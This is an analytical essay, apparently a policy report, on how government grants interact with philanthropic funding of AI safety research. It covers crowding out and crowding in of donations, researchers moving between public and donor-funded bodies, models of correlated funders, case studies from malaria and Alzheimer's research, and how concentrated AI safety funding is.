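If the government gives its 50 million to N, the donors move their 10 million from N to C. C gets 100 million in total and N gets 50 million, and the donors have nothing left in N to move. If the government gives its 50 million to C, the donors cut their giving to C from 90 million to 85 million and give the other 15 million to N, so C gets 135 million in total and N gets 15 million. The totals would be the same if the government gave 35 million to C and 15 million to N. Above 35 million, for each extra million the government gives to C, the donors move a million from C to N.

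When a is 0.8, the government still wants C to receive 120 million in total and N to receive 30 million. It can reach those totals by giving 20 million to C and 30 million to N, after which the donors put all their money into C. The government has to give N 10 million more than before because the donors have withdrawn 10 million from it.

Economists call it crowding out when public money causes private donors to give less to the same work. A public funder that counterweights donors is less exposed to this, because donors have little money to withdraw from the work it funds. In this example, they can withdraw at most 10 from neglected work, however much the government spends there. They give 90 to catastrophic-risk work, so they could offset a large public grant to it pound for pound.

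Public money can also have the opposite effect, called crowding in, and cause donors to give more. Suppose donors match each public million for C with a million that would otherwise have gone to neither kind of work. The government should then give 39 million to C and 11 million to N. But if donors take the matching money from another catastrophic-risk grant, one laboratory gains, another loses, and total funding for C rises only by the amount the government gives.

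| Assumption, with a at 0.8 | Public money to C | Public money to N | Final totals, C and N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors don't react | 30 | 20 | 120 and 30 |
| Donors want 90 per cent of all money in C | 20 | 30 | 120 and 30 |
| Donors match public money for C with new money | 39 | 11 | 168 and 21 |
| C and N are complements, and donors don't react | 10 | 40 | 100 and 50 |
| Returns fall more slowly, and donors don't react | 50 | 0 | 140 and 10 |

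### How donors to other causes have reacted

The economist James Andreoni (2019) explains in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* why, in theory, government grants could crowd out private donations completely. Suppose donors care only about how much a food bank can spend. If the government taxes them to give the food bank £1,000, they will cut their gifts by £1,000 to restore the total they wanted. Real donors may also enjoy giving or being seen to give, in which case they will cut their gifts by less.

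It is hard to measure how donors respond to government grants. After a hurricane, both the government and the public give more to the Red Cross, so grants can appear to attract gifts. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, describe how Abigail Payne dealt with this in an earlier study of American charities. She predicted each charity's grants from total government payments to individuals in its state, which should have little to do with how popular the charity was that year. Her estimate of crowding out then rose from zero to about 50 per cent.

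Andreoni and Payne's own study used a similar method on the tax returns of 8,062 American social-service charities between 1985 and 2002. A $1,000 grant reduced private donations by $727, because charities spent $137 less on fundraising after getting the grant, which cost them $772 in gifts. Donors' direct response to the grant was to give $45 more. Including the savings on fundraising, a charity ended up with $410 of the $1,000.

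The reason donations fall matters to a government because it can act if a charity has stopped asking for them. It could make its grant conditional on the charity keeping up its fundraising, which Andreoni and Payne suggest might work. A similar condition on donors would be useless if they had decided their money was no longer needed.

The $727 figure is less certain than it looks. In a draft of *Crowding out Both Sides of the Philanthropy Market*, Andreoni and Payne (2008) estimated crowding out at about 56 per cent across almost 3,100 charities. The final study left out environmental and youth groups because including them made the results extreme. In some versions of the analysis, donors' own reactions accounted for up to 30 per cent of the crowding out.

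Other countries' results differ even more. Andreoni reports that crowding out was close to 100 per cent among more than 13,000 Canadian charities, and that 64 per cent of it came from changes in fundraising. Direct gifts from individuals rose when a charity got a grant. An earlier version, Andreoni and Payne's *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, traced part of the fall in donations to a drop in gifts from other charities. That is a warning for AI safety, which gets most of its money from foundations and very little from small donors.

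Britain's National Lottery offers a better test. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications for lottery grants of over £60,000 made between 2002 and 2005. A panel of citizens scored each application and then met to choose the winners. Sometimes a charity won a grant while another with a slightly higher score lost. The two were presumably about equally good, so the loser's later income shows roughly what the winner's would have been without the grant. The winners' total income rose, so the grants didn't completely displace other money, and there was some evidence of crowding in. The effect was clearest for charities with incomes below £1 million a year, and it lasted well beyond the year of the award.

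Andreoni offers two explanations for crowding in. Winning a grant can show donors that a charity is good, which is more useful if they have never heard of it. A grant can also act as seed money. If a new building costs £10 million and nobody wants to pay for half a building, every donor may wait for the others. A large public grant makes the building likely to go ahead, so smaller gifts become worth making.

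University laboratories resemble AI safety groups more than food banks do, but they are harder to study. Payne (2001), in *Measuring the Effect of Federal Research Funding on Private Donations*, notes that American universities had become more involved in the politics of research funding. A university with a good lobbyist may well have a good fundraiser too, so public and private money could increase together without either causing the other to increase.

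*Research grants crowding out and crowding in donations to higher education*, by Gannaway, Heutel and Price, uses records of every private donation to one large public university from 1938 to 2012. When the university won NSF research grants, more people donated but the average gift was smaller. Research money from other federal agencies had no such effects. The NSF's reputation may impress donors, though this is a guess, and the results may not apply to other universities.

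### What carries over to AI

These percentages don't transfer directly to AI safety. The American charities received an average of $787,000 a year in donations, while Coefficient can give a single laboratory more than 200 times as much. The charities lost gifts mostly because they did less fundraising, and this effect is probably small in a field where the biggest donor finds most of its grants itself. A laboratory with a new public grant might still ask Coefficient for less money.

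The theory of complete crowding out fits Coefficient much better than it fits an ordinary donor. Coefficient's staff follow the field closely and would know about a large public grant. They also care about results and ask what would happen without their money, so if a government fully funds a laboratory, they have a good reason to spend elsewhere.

When a government funds a project that a donor would have funded anyway, whether it achieves anything depends on where the donor spends the money instead. Suppose Coefficient Giving was about to give an AI control laboratory £10 million, and a government gives it the £10 million first. Coefficient says it turns down good proposals, so it would probably spend the money on another catastrophic-risk project. The laboratory's budget would be unchanged, so a study of its accounts would show complete crowding out. But total funding for catastrophic-risk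 work would still have risen by £10 million. In effect, the government would have paid for a project that Coefficient had rejected and no minister had chosen.

The donors in the model, who keep 90 per cent of all money in C, would instead move some of the £10 million to neglected work. There is no sign that Coefficient has such a target. Its AI safety commitments have grown far faster than public grants, partly because forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have shortened, so a few million pounds of public money probably has little effect on its decisions. Donors could react more strongly if governments began to spend hundreds of millions.

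In one case, a smaller funder made grants in an area before Coefficient Giving made much larger ones. In its 2025 appeal for more donors, Coefficient admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile. It said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making grants there, and that it was now trying to catch up. Coefficient therefore expanded despite the smaller fund's presence, contrary to what simple crowding out would predict. It may have done so for its own reasons, though, in which case the smaller fund didn't crowd it in either.

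### Matches

Coefficient has sometimes offered formal matches, giving a dollar for each dollar a grantee raises elsewhere. Grantees that limit their dependence on one source create what Coefficient calls implicit matches. If a grantee will accept at most a share s of its budget from Coefficient, each dollar from someone else lets it accept up to s/(1 − s) dollars more from Coefficient. That is one dollar if the limit is 50 per cent and 67 cents if it is 40 per cent.

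A public grant unlocks this money only if the limit is what's stopping Coefficient from giving more. If Coefficient has already given the grantee all it wants to, the public grant won't lead it to give more. The limit also doesn't apply to some grantees. Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, will initially have no other funder, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

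Few policy groups are suitable for public money, so a government would find such matches mainly among technical laboratories. It should first ask Coefficient how much more it would give, and whether it would take that money from a similar laboratory's grant.

The Alignment Project is the clearest public example in AI safety of other funders joining in. The UK government's launch announcement in July 2025, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, invited more governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute. Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote on Bluesky that about 100 applications were very promising but that the programme was £13 million to £17 million short.

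Six partners then joined: OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The AI Security Institute said the additional money came to £12 million, just below the bottom of Irving's range. At the programme's average award of £450,000, that would pay for about 27 of the 60 projects.

This looks like crowding in, and both of Andreoni's explanations fit. The institute's reviewers had shown that good proposals existed, and the original partners had already paid for a large part of the programme. A third explanation may matter more in a field so short of grantmakers. The institute had already found and judged the proposals, so a company could support dozens of alignment projects without hiring anyone to choose them.

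But the £12 million is an upper limit on the private money that the public programme crowded in. Part of it came from another government. OpenAI said its £5.6 million complemented its own alignment research, and it might have given outside researchers the same amount without the programme. If so, the British programme changed which researchers got OpenAI's money but not how much OpenAI gave them in total.

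A researcher could test this much as Andreoni, Payne and Smith did for lottery grants. Of the proposals on the institute's shortlist, 41 narrowly missed out. If the institute shared its reviewers' scores, the researcher could compare the lowest-scoring winners with the highest-scoring rejected proposals and see which group later raised more from donors. The groups would be small, but a large difference would be informative. Crowding in is most likely for people whom donors didn't already know, such as an economist new to the field. Coefficient already knows Redwood Research, so it would learn very little about it from a public grant.

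### Staff can move too

The model includes funding but not the limited supply of experienced researchers. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to consider larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for the best people. If donors and governments both want the same 50 researchers, part of any new money goes into higher pay.

Suppose that 1 per cent more pay attracts 1 per cent more researchers. Doubling the money for salaries then raises both pay and staff numbers by about 41 per cent, because 1.41 times 1.41 is about 2. If this happens only in catastrophic-risk work, an increase in C does half as much good as the model assumed. With a at 0.8, the government should then give only 10 to C and 40 to N. But if researchers who can study fraud or test validity are just as scarce, the two effects cancel and the best split stays at 30 and 20. A shortage of researchers is therefore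 a reason to prefer neglected work only if the shortage is milder in that work.

Resolution shows how this competition can involve the state. Irving, who now leads Resolution, left Google DeepMind for the UK institute, where he officially started as a research director in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. According to Resolution's launch announcement, three of its seven founders, including Irving, came from the institute, and more researchers joined from the institute's alignment team. That team had run the Alignment Project. Alex Holness-Tofts, one of Resolution's founders, had led the project's strategy and operations, according to his MATS profile.

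Of Coefficient's $160 million, Resolution will get $108 million in any case, and the other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution says it pays well above the norm at nonprofits and universities, though it won't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. It hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

The grant does not appear to have caused Irving to leave. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he is moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He calls the institute his favourite job so far, urges others to apply for his post and plans to stay on as an adviser. He also says he will start a nonprofit, and he wrote this before Resolution had announced its launch, let alone the grant. His colleagues had a scientific reason to follow him, because they had already worked with Timaeus, the research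 group Resolution's other founders came from, and both groups thought they could do more together.

There is also no evidence that the departures ended plans for a second round of the Alignment Project, because the AI Security Institute gave no reason for the change.

The case does show that a donor can quickly build an organisation around people who have just been running a public programme. Resolution says it went from its first conversation with Coefficient to a confirmed grant in only six weeks. Few governments could make a counter-offer of that size that quickly, or pay one research team so much more than other civil servants.

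The field may lose little research when a researcher moves from the institute to Resolution. They work on similar problems, perhaps with more computing power, and Resolution plans to publish openly by default. It will also use a small part of the grant to fund other people's alignment research. Irving argues that independent research matters because safety work inside AI companies covers too narrow a range of strategies.

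The state loses more than the field does, because part of Irving's job was advising the government. In his first few days he checked the technical details of the commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit, and by the end he spent about 80 per cent of his time on broad work across the institute's research teams. A nonprofit in California can publish a good paper on alignment, but it can't easily replace an official who warns ministers about loopholes in companies' promises.

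Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other new organisations. It also doesn't plan to train people who still need a lot of guidance, and worries that this could reduce their opportunities. A government that trains such people will amplify the donors' agenda, intentionally or not, if they later join donor-funded laboratories. Graduates of donor-funded courses have also moved in the other direction and now work at the institute.

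Public teams working on subjects that donors neglect face less competition from them for staff. A donor who doesn't fund research on hiring discrimination has no reason to recruit the government's experts on it, though companies that sell hiring software might.

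## Do funders who think alike narrow a research field?

The model of the government's budget treated donors as if they shared one opinion about where money should go. Manifund's bulletin lists thirteen funders with figures for their giving, but they may have far fewer than thirteen separate opinions. Some could be correlated funders, whose judgements tend to be right or wrong together because they share advisers, beliefs or sources of money.

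### How many opinions do ten funders have?

Suppose ten funders each estimate how valuable a line of research would be, and each estimate is off by some random error. Let the variance of one funder's error, meaning the average of its square, be 1. Let r be the correlation between any two funders' errors. It is 0 if one funder's mistake tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always make the same mistake. If we average the estimates of n funders, the variance of the average is

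(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

With ten independent funders this is 0.1. If r is 0.5, it is 0.55, slightly worse than the 0.5 that two independent funders would get. An eleventh like-minded funder lowers it only to 0.545, and even a thousand more couldn't get it below 0.5.

Adding one independent funder helps far more than adding an eleventh like-minded one. The best average weights each source by the inverse of its variance, so the group of ten gets a weight of 1/0.55, or about 1.82, and the newcomer gets 1. The variance of the combined estimate is then 1/(1.82 + 1), or about 0.355. Even if the newcomer's typical error were eight times as large as everyone else's, it would still be worth about as much as an eleventh like-minded funder, as long as its opinion got less than 1 per cent of the weight.

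This calculation assumes that all the funders are equally accurate, that every pair of the original ten is equally correlated, and that errors average to zero. If everyone overrates the same research by the same amount, averaging won't remove the mistake. It also assumes that someone knows the correlations and uses them to choose the weights. If the newcomer gets one vote in eleven instead, the variance falls only to 0.463.

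In practice a funder's influence depends on how much it spends, and nobody averages the estimates. If one of the ten like-minded funders controls half the money and the other nine share the rest equally, weighting the estimates by spending gives a variance of 0.64, compared with 0.55 when they are weighted equally. Nobody seems to have measured r for AI safety funders, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

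A government ministry that funds whatever Coefficient Giving rejects isn't judging projects independently, so its choices add no new information about which projects are good.

### Spreading researchers over rival approaches

Averaging opinions helps a field judge one proposal accurately, but the field also has to try several approaches at once because nobody knows in advance which will work.

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members among rival approaches to one question. Suppose six teams are looking for the cause of a disease. Approach A has a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and approach B has a 30 per cent chance. If an approach is sound, each team using it has a 50 per cent chance of finding the answer. The community has a 59 per cent chance of success if all six teams use A, and a 66 per cent chance if four use A and two use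 B. The fifth and sixth teams would add little to A because the other four would probably find the answer if A is sound.

But each team would have better odds on A, so if each cared only about its own chance of finding the truth, all six would choose A. According to Shahar Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Kitcher showed that scientists who want credit can do better as a community. Suppose the teams on a successful approach share a prize equally. When all six are on A, each can expect about 10 per cent of a prize, while a team that switched to B could expect 15 per cent. One team would therefore switch, raising the community's chance of success to 64 per cent. A second team would gain nothing by switching, so the desire for credit produces most of the possible improvement but not all.

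Michael Strevens later studied the priority rule, which gives all the credit to the first team to make a discovery. The rule makes some sense because society gains little when a second team discovers the same thing.

Avin objects that scientists in these models choose their own projects, whereas in reality someone has to agree to pay. A single donor could fund four teams on A and two on B, so a field with one funder doesn't have to be narrow. The danger is that the donor misjudges the approaches. If it thought A had a 90 per cent chance of being sound and B only 5 per cent, it would put all six teams on A. Ten donors with the same mistaken belief would do the same, and the field would be worse off than with one donor whose estimates were right.

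### Hearing too much from colleagues

Kevin Zollman's models include what scientists learn from one another. In one example, doctors have to choose between two treatments without knowing which is better. Each doctor uses only the treatment she thinks is better, then revises her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

The better treatment can do badly at first by chance. If every doctor hears about the early failures, they may all give it up, and nobody will collect the results that would have changed their minds. If results spread slowly, a few doctors will keep using it long enough to find out that it works. In the simulations in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007), a community could be more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results, but it also took longer to reach a conclusion.

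Zollman's later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), uses the history of stomach ulcers as an example. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria, many doctors dismissed the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and the idea took about thirty years to recover. Zollman found that an unpopular idea can be kept alive long enough for evidence to accumulate either by limiting the flow of information or by having scientists start with extreme beliefs that they are slow to give up. When he combined the two, the scientists never agreed, even after plenty of evidence had come in.

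Other philosophers varied the model's settings and found that less communication helps only in certain conditions. They think limiting communication is bad advice in general. That is plausible, because early bad luck is much less likely to mislead anyone if the trials are large or one treatment is clearly better.

Some evidence comes from an experiment with real people, which Stafford describes in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*. Groups solved problems over many rounds. People who constantly saw each other's answers explored too little, while those who saw them only every third round explored enough on their own and could still copy a good answer when somebody found one.

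Funders who share their views on every grant are like the doctors who hear everything. If an early project on, say, auditing hiring software goes badly, they might all lose interest in the subject.

### Exploring a landscape of ideas

The doctors' case has only two options, but *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models a topic as a map of many possible research approaches, where the height of each point represents how significant the results would be. Simulated scientists search the map for high ground and can see only what is near them. Some ignore everyone else and climb, "followers" go where others have been, and "mavericks" avoid those places. Mavericks made much better progress than followers, and adding a few of them to a community of followers helped the followers too. Weisberg and Muldoon took this as a reason for scientists to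 divide their labour.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argued in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that deliberately looking for novelty is not necessarily the best strategy, and that errors had led Weisberg and Muldoon to their conclusion about dividing labour.

Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, built another version with explorers, who look for new approaches, and extractors, who develop existing ones. In an early draft, Thoma reported that a mixture of the two helped except when scientists could only take small steps, the only kind of movement Weisberg and Muldoon had studied. So the benefit of mavericks depends a lot on how easily a scientist can jump to a distant idea, and we can't learn from these models how easy that is in any particular field.

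Avin added a central funder to the map. His scientists spend two to seven years on a project, hand in the results and apply for money to work on the best neighbouring spot. The funder chooses between them and newcomers who propose projects at random places. Once a project is completed, it has no value for anyone else. A major discovery also makes similar projects less valuable and creates a new hill elsewhere. Avin simulated 50 years of research, ran each version five times and added up the significance of the results.

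One of his funders works roughly like peer review. It can judge only projects within two steps of something scientists have already tried, so it rejects everything further away and picks the best of the rest. On maps of 100 by 100 points or more, this funder did significantly worse than one that chose at random, because the random funder sometimes funded projects that reviewers couldn't have judged. Small maps had far fewer such projects, and in an earlier version of the model, informed choice did slightly better than random choice on small maps.

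The two-step limit is a guess, but Avin based it on a study of real reviewers. They gave their highest scores to proposals in which about half the key terms were new to the literature, and much lower scores when more than 70 per cent were new. When he let the funder see four or five steps, the funder no longer did clearly worse than random choice.

Other features of the model also favour exploration. All the scientists are equally skilled, so the funder gains nothing by backing people with a good record. Old hills also lose value while new ones appear far away. Avin says nobody should base policy directly on a single idealised model.

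His model also has only one funder, but we can extend it to several. Ten funders who can judge only the same part of the map see no more of it than one does. An eleventh that employs sociologists or statisticians might see a part that the others have had to ignore.

A funder with its own source of money can still reinforce other funders' biases. Holman and Bruner studied how industry can bias research without corrupting anyone. Suppose honest scientists use different methods, and a company funds those whose methods happen to favour its product. With more money, those scientists publish more and look more successful. If an independent funder then rewards success, it will back the same people and make the bias worse. A government that chose AI safety grantees by their publication records could reproduce philanthropic donors' preferences in the same way.

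### Malaria and the Gates Foundation

In February 2008 The New York Times reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, the head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme. He complained that the Gates Foundation, which had spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research since 2000, had too much influence over the field, according to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008). Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", with each one's funding linked to that of others in the group. According to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*, he thought this gave them an interest in protecting each other's work and made it hard to get an independent opinion.

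The foundation rejected this. Tadataka Yamada, who ran its global health programme, told The New York Times that it didn't hold the scientists it funded captive and that it encouraged outside review. Kochi had an interest too, since he also feared the WHO would lose its policymaking role, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008).

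The memo arose from a disagreement about IPTi, a treatment in which infants get occasional doses of a malaria drug whether or not they are ill. D'Souza and Parkhurst (2018), in *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, reconstructed what happened from documents and 29 interviews. In a 2001 trial in Tanzania, IPTi cut malaria cases among infants by 59 per cent. The Gates Foundation then funded a consortium of researchers, which announced in 2003 that it would get IPTi into policy and practice within five years. So the same scientists were testing the treatment and working towards its adoption.

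A WHO panel recommended IPTi in October 2006. Early in 2007, new trials reported severe adverse reactions, and that October the panel withdrew its recommendation until it had more data. The foundation, impatient with the WHO, had meanwhile commissioned a separate review from the US Institute of Medicine, which concluded in 2008 that IPTi deserved further investment. The WHO panel endorsed it in April 2009. Across all the trials, IPTi cut malaria by about 30 per cent, roughly half the reduction in the first trial.

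Kochi was right that people committed to the treatment were pushing it before the evidence was ready. But the foundation had funded the IPTi studies, so the bad news apparently came from its own grantees, which doesn't fit the idea of a cartel very well. The treatment also proved good enough for the WHO to recommend, though only one country had adopted it as national policy a decade later, according to Malaria Consortium's *Reducing malaria morbidity in infants through intermittent preventive treatment in Nigeria*.

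The foundation also funded research on a related treatment for older children, which went much more smoothly. The first trial, in Senegal, found 86 per cent protection, and the average across trials was 75 per cent. Researchers met informally with the WHO and national officials to decide which questions still needed answers, and never formed a consortium to promote the treatment. The WHO panel backed it unanimously in 2011. D'Souza and Parkhurst's interviewees considered this a model process, so a dominant donor doesn't necessarily cause a bad process. It probably mattered a lot that the evidence was more consistent and that nobody had promised a result by a deadline.

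Reviewers without ties to the Gates Foundation would have been hard to find. McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009), in *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation’s grant-making programme for global health*, counted $8.95 billion in health grants over ten years, 65 per cent of which went to 20 organisations. The WHO was the foundation's fourth-largest grantee, according to Crosscut's *'The Lancet' critique of the Gates Foundation* (2009). Yet a WHO official attacked the foundation and a WHO panel withdrew its support for a treatment the foundation favoured, so grantees don't always defer to their donors.

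The foundation had a clearer effect on the choice of subjects. Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria in 2007. The foundation then put much of its emphasis on a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease but wouldn't stop a vaccinated person from catching it, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*. That makes sense if the aim is eradication, but a health minister who mainly wanted fewer sick children next year might have chosen a different vaccine.

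### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's research has many funders, including the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), charities and drug companies. Critics say most of them backed the same idea for decades, the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that a protein fragment called beta-amyloid builds up in the brain and starts the damage that leads to dementia. In 2019 the health news site STAT reported that scientists with other theories had struggled to win grants, publish in leading journals and get promoted, and that they blamed the influence of amyloid's supporters. Meanwhile, one amyloid-targeting drug after another failed in trials.

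But the funders had good reasons for their choice. Rare inherited mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and another mutation that reduces amyloid seems to protect against the disease. In a trial of almost 1,800 people, lecanemab, a drug that clears amyloid from the brain, slowed decline by 27 per cent over 18 months. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and some doctors doubt that patients would notice it. Some patients also had swelling or bleeding in the brain.

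The lecanemab trial suggests that amyloid does contribute to the disease, so the funders weren't all simply wrong. But it doesn't show whether they spent too much on amyloid. If they had spent a third of the money on inflammation or infection instead, there might be a better drug by now, or no drug at all. This case fits the correlation arithmetic better than malaria does, because a scientist turned down by one funder could apply to several others, whose advisers might well have held the same view.

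### After a leading scientist dies

Case studies like these can't show what would have happened without the dominant idea. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) came closer by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared these scientists' 3,076 small fields with 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

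After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field than they would otherwise have, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The newcomers, who had mostly worked on other subjects, studied the field's usual questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere. The number of their papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent.

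The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders out on purpose. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on NIH grant panels and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent person. After the stars died, outsiders' papers increased by about 18 per cent in the fields of those with above-average NIH funding, compared with about 1 per cent for the rest. There is weaker evidence that outsiders were less likely to enter if the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held a large share of the field's funding.

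A dominant donor could put off applicants in a similar way. Bo and colleagues think calls for technical work have this effect. But donors aren't scientists, and a researcher can work more easily alongside a famous rival than without money.

These results don't show that the fields were better off without their stars. The rise in total publications was small and might have been due to chance. The newcomers didn't publish more overall, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other fields. Azoulay and colleagues point out that the stars had probably done a lot of good over their careers, and that the findings may not apply outside the life sciences.

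### When diversity costs too much

The first drawback of diversity is that it spreads money thinly. Suppose exactly one of four treatments works, and a hospital can afford one trial big enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting its benefit. If the hospital instead divides the patients equally among four trials, one for each treatment, the trial of the treatment that works will have only a 37 per cent chance of detecting the benefit.

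If the four treatments are equally promising, the hospital should still run the four small trials. They have a 37 per cent chance of finding the right treatment, compared with about 23 per cent for one large trial of a treatment picked at random. But if doctors have good reason to think one treatment has a 70 per cent chance of being the right one, a large trial of that treatment has a 63 per cent chance of success. The case for concentrating money therefore depends on the quality of the experts' judgement, which critics of a dominant donor doubt.

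Diversity also means funding weak approaches. In the example of the six teams, suppose B has only a 5 per cent chance of being sound. Moving one team from A to B then makes almost no difference to the chance of success, and dividing the teams equally lowers it from 59 to 55 per cent. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended peer review in 1962 partly for this reason, according to Avin. He accepted that reviewers would sometimes reject a brilliant original project, because they would also keep out "cranks and dabblers". The philosopher Donald Gillies thinks this is the wrong trade-off, since one missed breakthrough can be a far greater loss than many failed projects.

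Finally, funders may agree because the evidence is good. The r in the formula is the correlation between funders' errors, which we can't measure from their opinions alone because we don't know their errors until we know the truth. Ten doctors who all recommend washing hands before surgery agree because the evidence supports it, and a hospital would have no good reason to look for an eleventh who disagrees.

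When funders agree, their accuracy also depends on whether they shared evidence or only an opinion. Suppose ten funders each have one independent piece of evidence, and an estimate based on any one piece has an error variance of 1. If they share all the evidence and interpret it correctly, they will all reach the same estimate, with an error variance of 0.1. That is as accurate as the average of ten independent funders' estimates. If nine of them instead adopt the tenth's opinion, they will agree just as completely, but the error variance will be 1.

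So agreement among funders doesn't prove that a field is a monoculture, where so much work rests on the same assumptions or methods that one mistake affects most of it. An outsider would have to find out how the funders came to agree. If several teams with different methods and no stake in the answer have tested an idea and it has held up, as with the malaria treatment for older children, the funders are probably right to back it. If most of the funders rely on the same few advisers, a government could learn more by paying someone else to test the idea than by adding its money to theirs.

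## Is AI safety research a monoculture?

People who call AI safety research a monoculture may mean that one donor supplies most of the money, that the donors think alike, or that the researchers all do much the same thing. Only the last is a monoculture in the strict sense. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, one donor could fund ten rival approaches, and donors could think alike even if none of them supplied most of the money.

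### How concentrated is the money?

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's share of a market and adding up the squares. One divided by that sum gives an effective number. For funders with shares s₁, s₂ and so on, it is

1/(s₁² + s₂² + …)

Ten funders of equal size have an effective number of 10. If one of them gives 90 per cent of the money and the other nine split the rest equally, the effective number is only 1.2.

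By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72 per cent of the money in 2025, and the effective number of funders was 1.85. Under the 2026 forecasts, Coefficient's share falls to 54 per cent and the effective number rises to 3.03, so the money from the bulletin's thirteen funders would be about as concentrated as if three funders gave equal amounts. The table shows how much these results depend on the inputs.

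| Assumption | Coefficient's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Manifund's figures | 72% | 1.85 |
| 2025, using Coefficient's own figure of $351m | 69% | 2.00 |
| 2026, Manifund's forecasts | 54% | 3.03 |
| 2026, if the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing and Longview gives the same as in 2025 | 68% | 2.07 |
| 2026, if $200m of Coefficient's $1bn goes to risks other than AI | 48% | 3.54 |

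Most of the apparent improvement depends on forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation and Longview will give more. If neither does, the field will be almost as concentrated as in 2025. That is probably too pessimistic, since Longview says it expects a substantially bigger year. On the other hand, Manifund describes Coefficient's billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. The $200 million in the last row is only a guess at how much that matters.

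The table also leaves out some donors. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, has given $450,000 over two years to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). Manifund's database of past grants, Trace, lists more than 800 funders, though Manifund warns that AI did most of the sorting by cause and that some totals are guesses. Small donors barely change the result, since another 500 giving $100,000 each would raise the effective number for 2026 only from 3.03 to 3.20.

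None of this includes governments or companies. A mathematician with a university salary can ignore Coefficient, but a small nonprofit that studies loss of control probably can't.

### Shared money and shared advisers

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient's money, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, while Jaan Tallinn is providing $34 million. Tallinn had co-funded a round before, with the Future of Life Institute (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), but that institute was a separate source of money from Coefficient.

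Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which donors rely on part-time evaluators to recommend grants. At its launch, Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The amounts on the launch list total about $24 million, but Lightcone expects to grant about $45 million in the first round. It no longer publishes most funders' contributions, so outsiders can't tell where nearly half of the money comes from.

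If we count by whose money it is, and treat everything Coefficient gives as Tuna and Moskovitz's, their share of expected giving in 2026 rises only from 54 to 56 per cent. The overlap matters more to an applicant whom Coefficient has turned down, because Tuna and Moskovitz now partly fund two of the other places where she might apply.

The funders may rely on different judgements. Lightcone's fifteen evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. That view is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's large grants for keeping untrustworthy systems under control.

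The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method also protects unusual opinions. Each evaluator estimates how much good would come from giving each applicant more money. An algorithm then takes the evaluators in turn and allocates some money according to each one's estimates. A project can therefore get a grant because one evaluator rates it highly, even if the others think it is worthless. A committee that averaged the scores would probably reject such a project.

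The evaluators overlap, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve evaluators, and two of them, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, are now also evaluators for Lightcone.

Coefficient also advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety, so its influence extends beyond its own grants. Coefficient Giving said in its appeal for more funders that other donors could correct its blind spots, and it welcomed the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Longview as independent sources of advice. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes its own decisions, but its founder, JueYan Zhang, belongs to the same professional network. He is on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme with Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI for Open Philanthropy, and Percy Liang, whom Coefficient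 paid to create Cybench. The programme's former leader, Michael Belinsky, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

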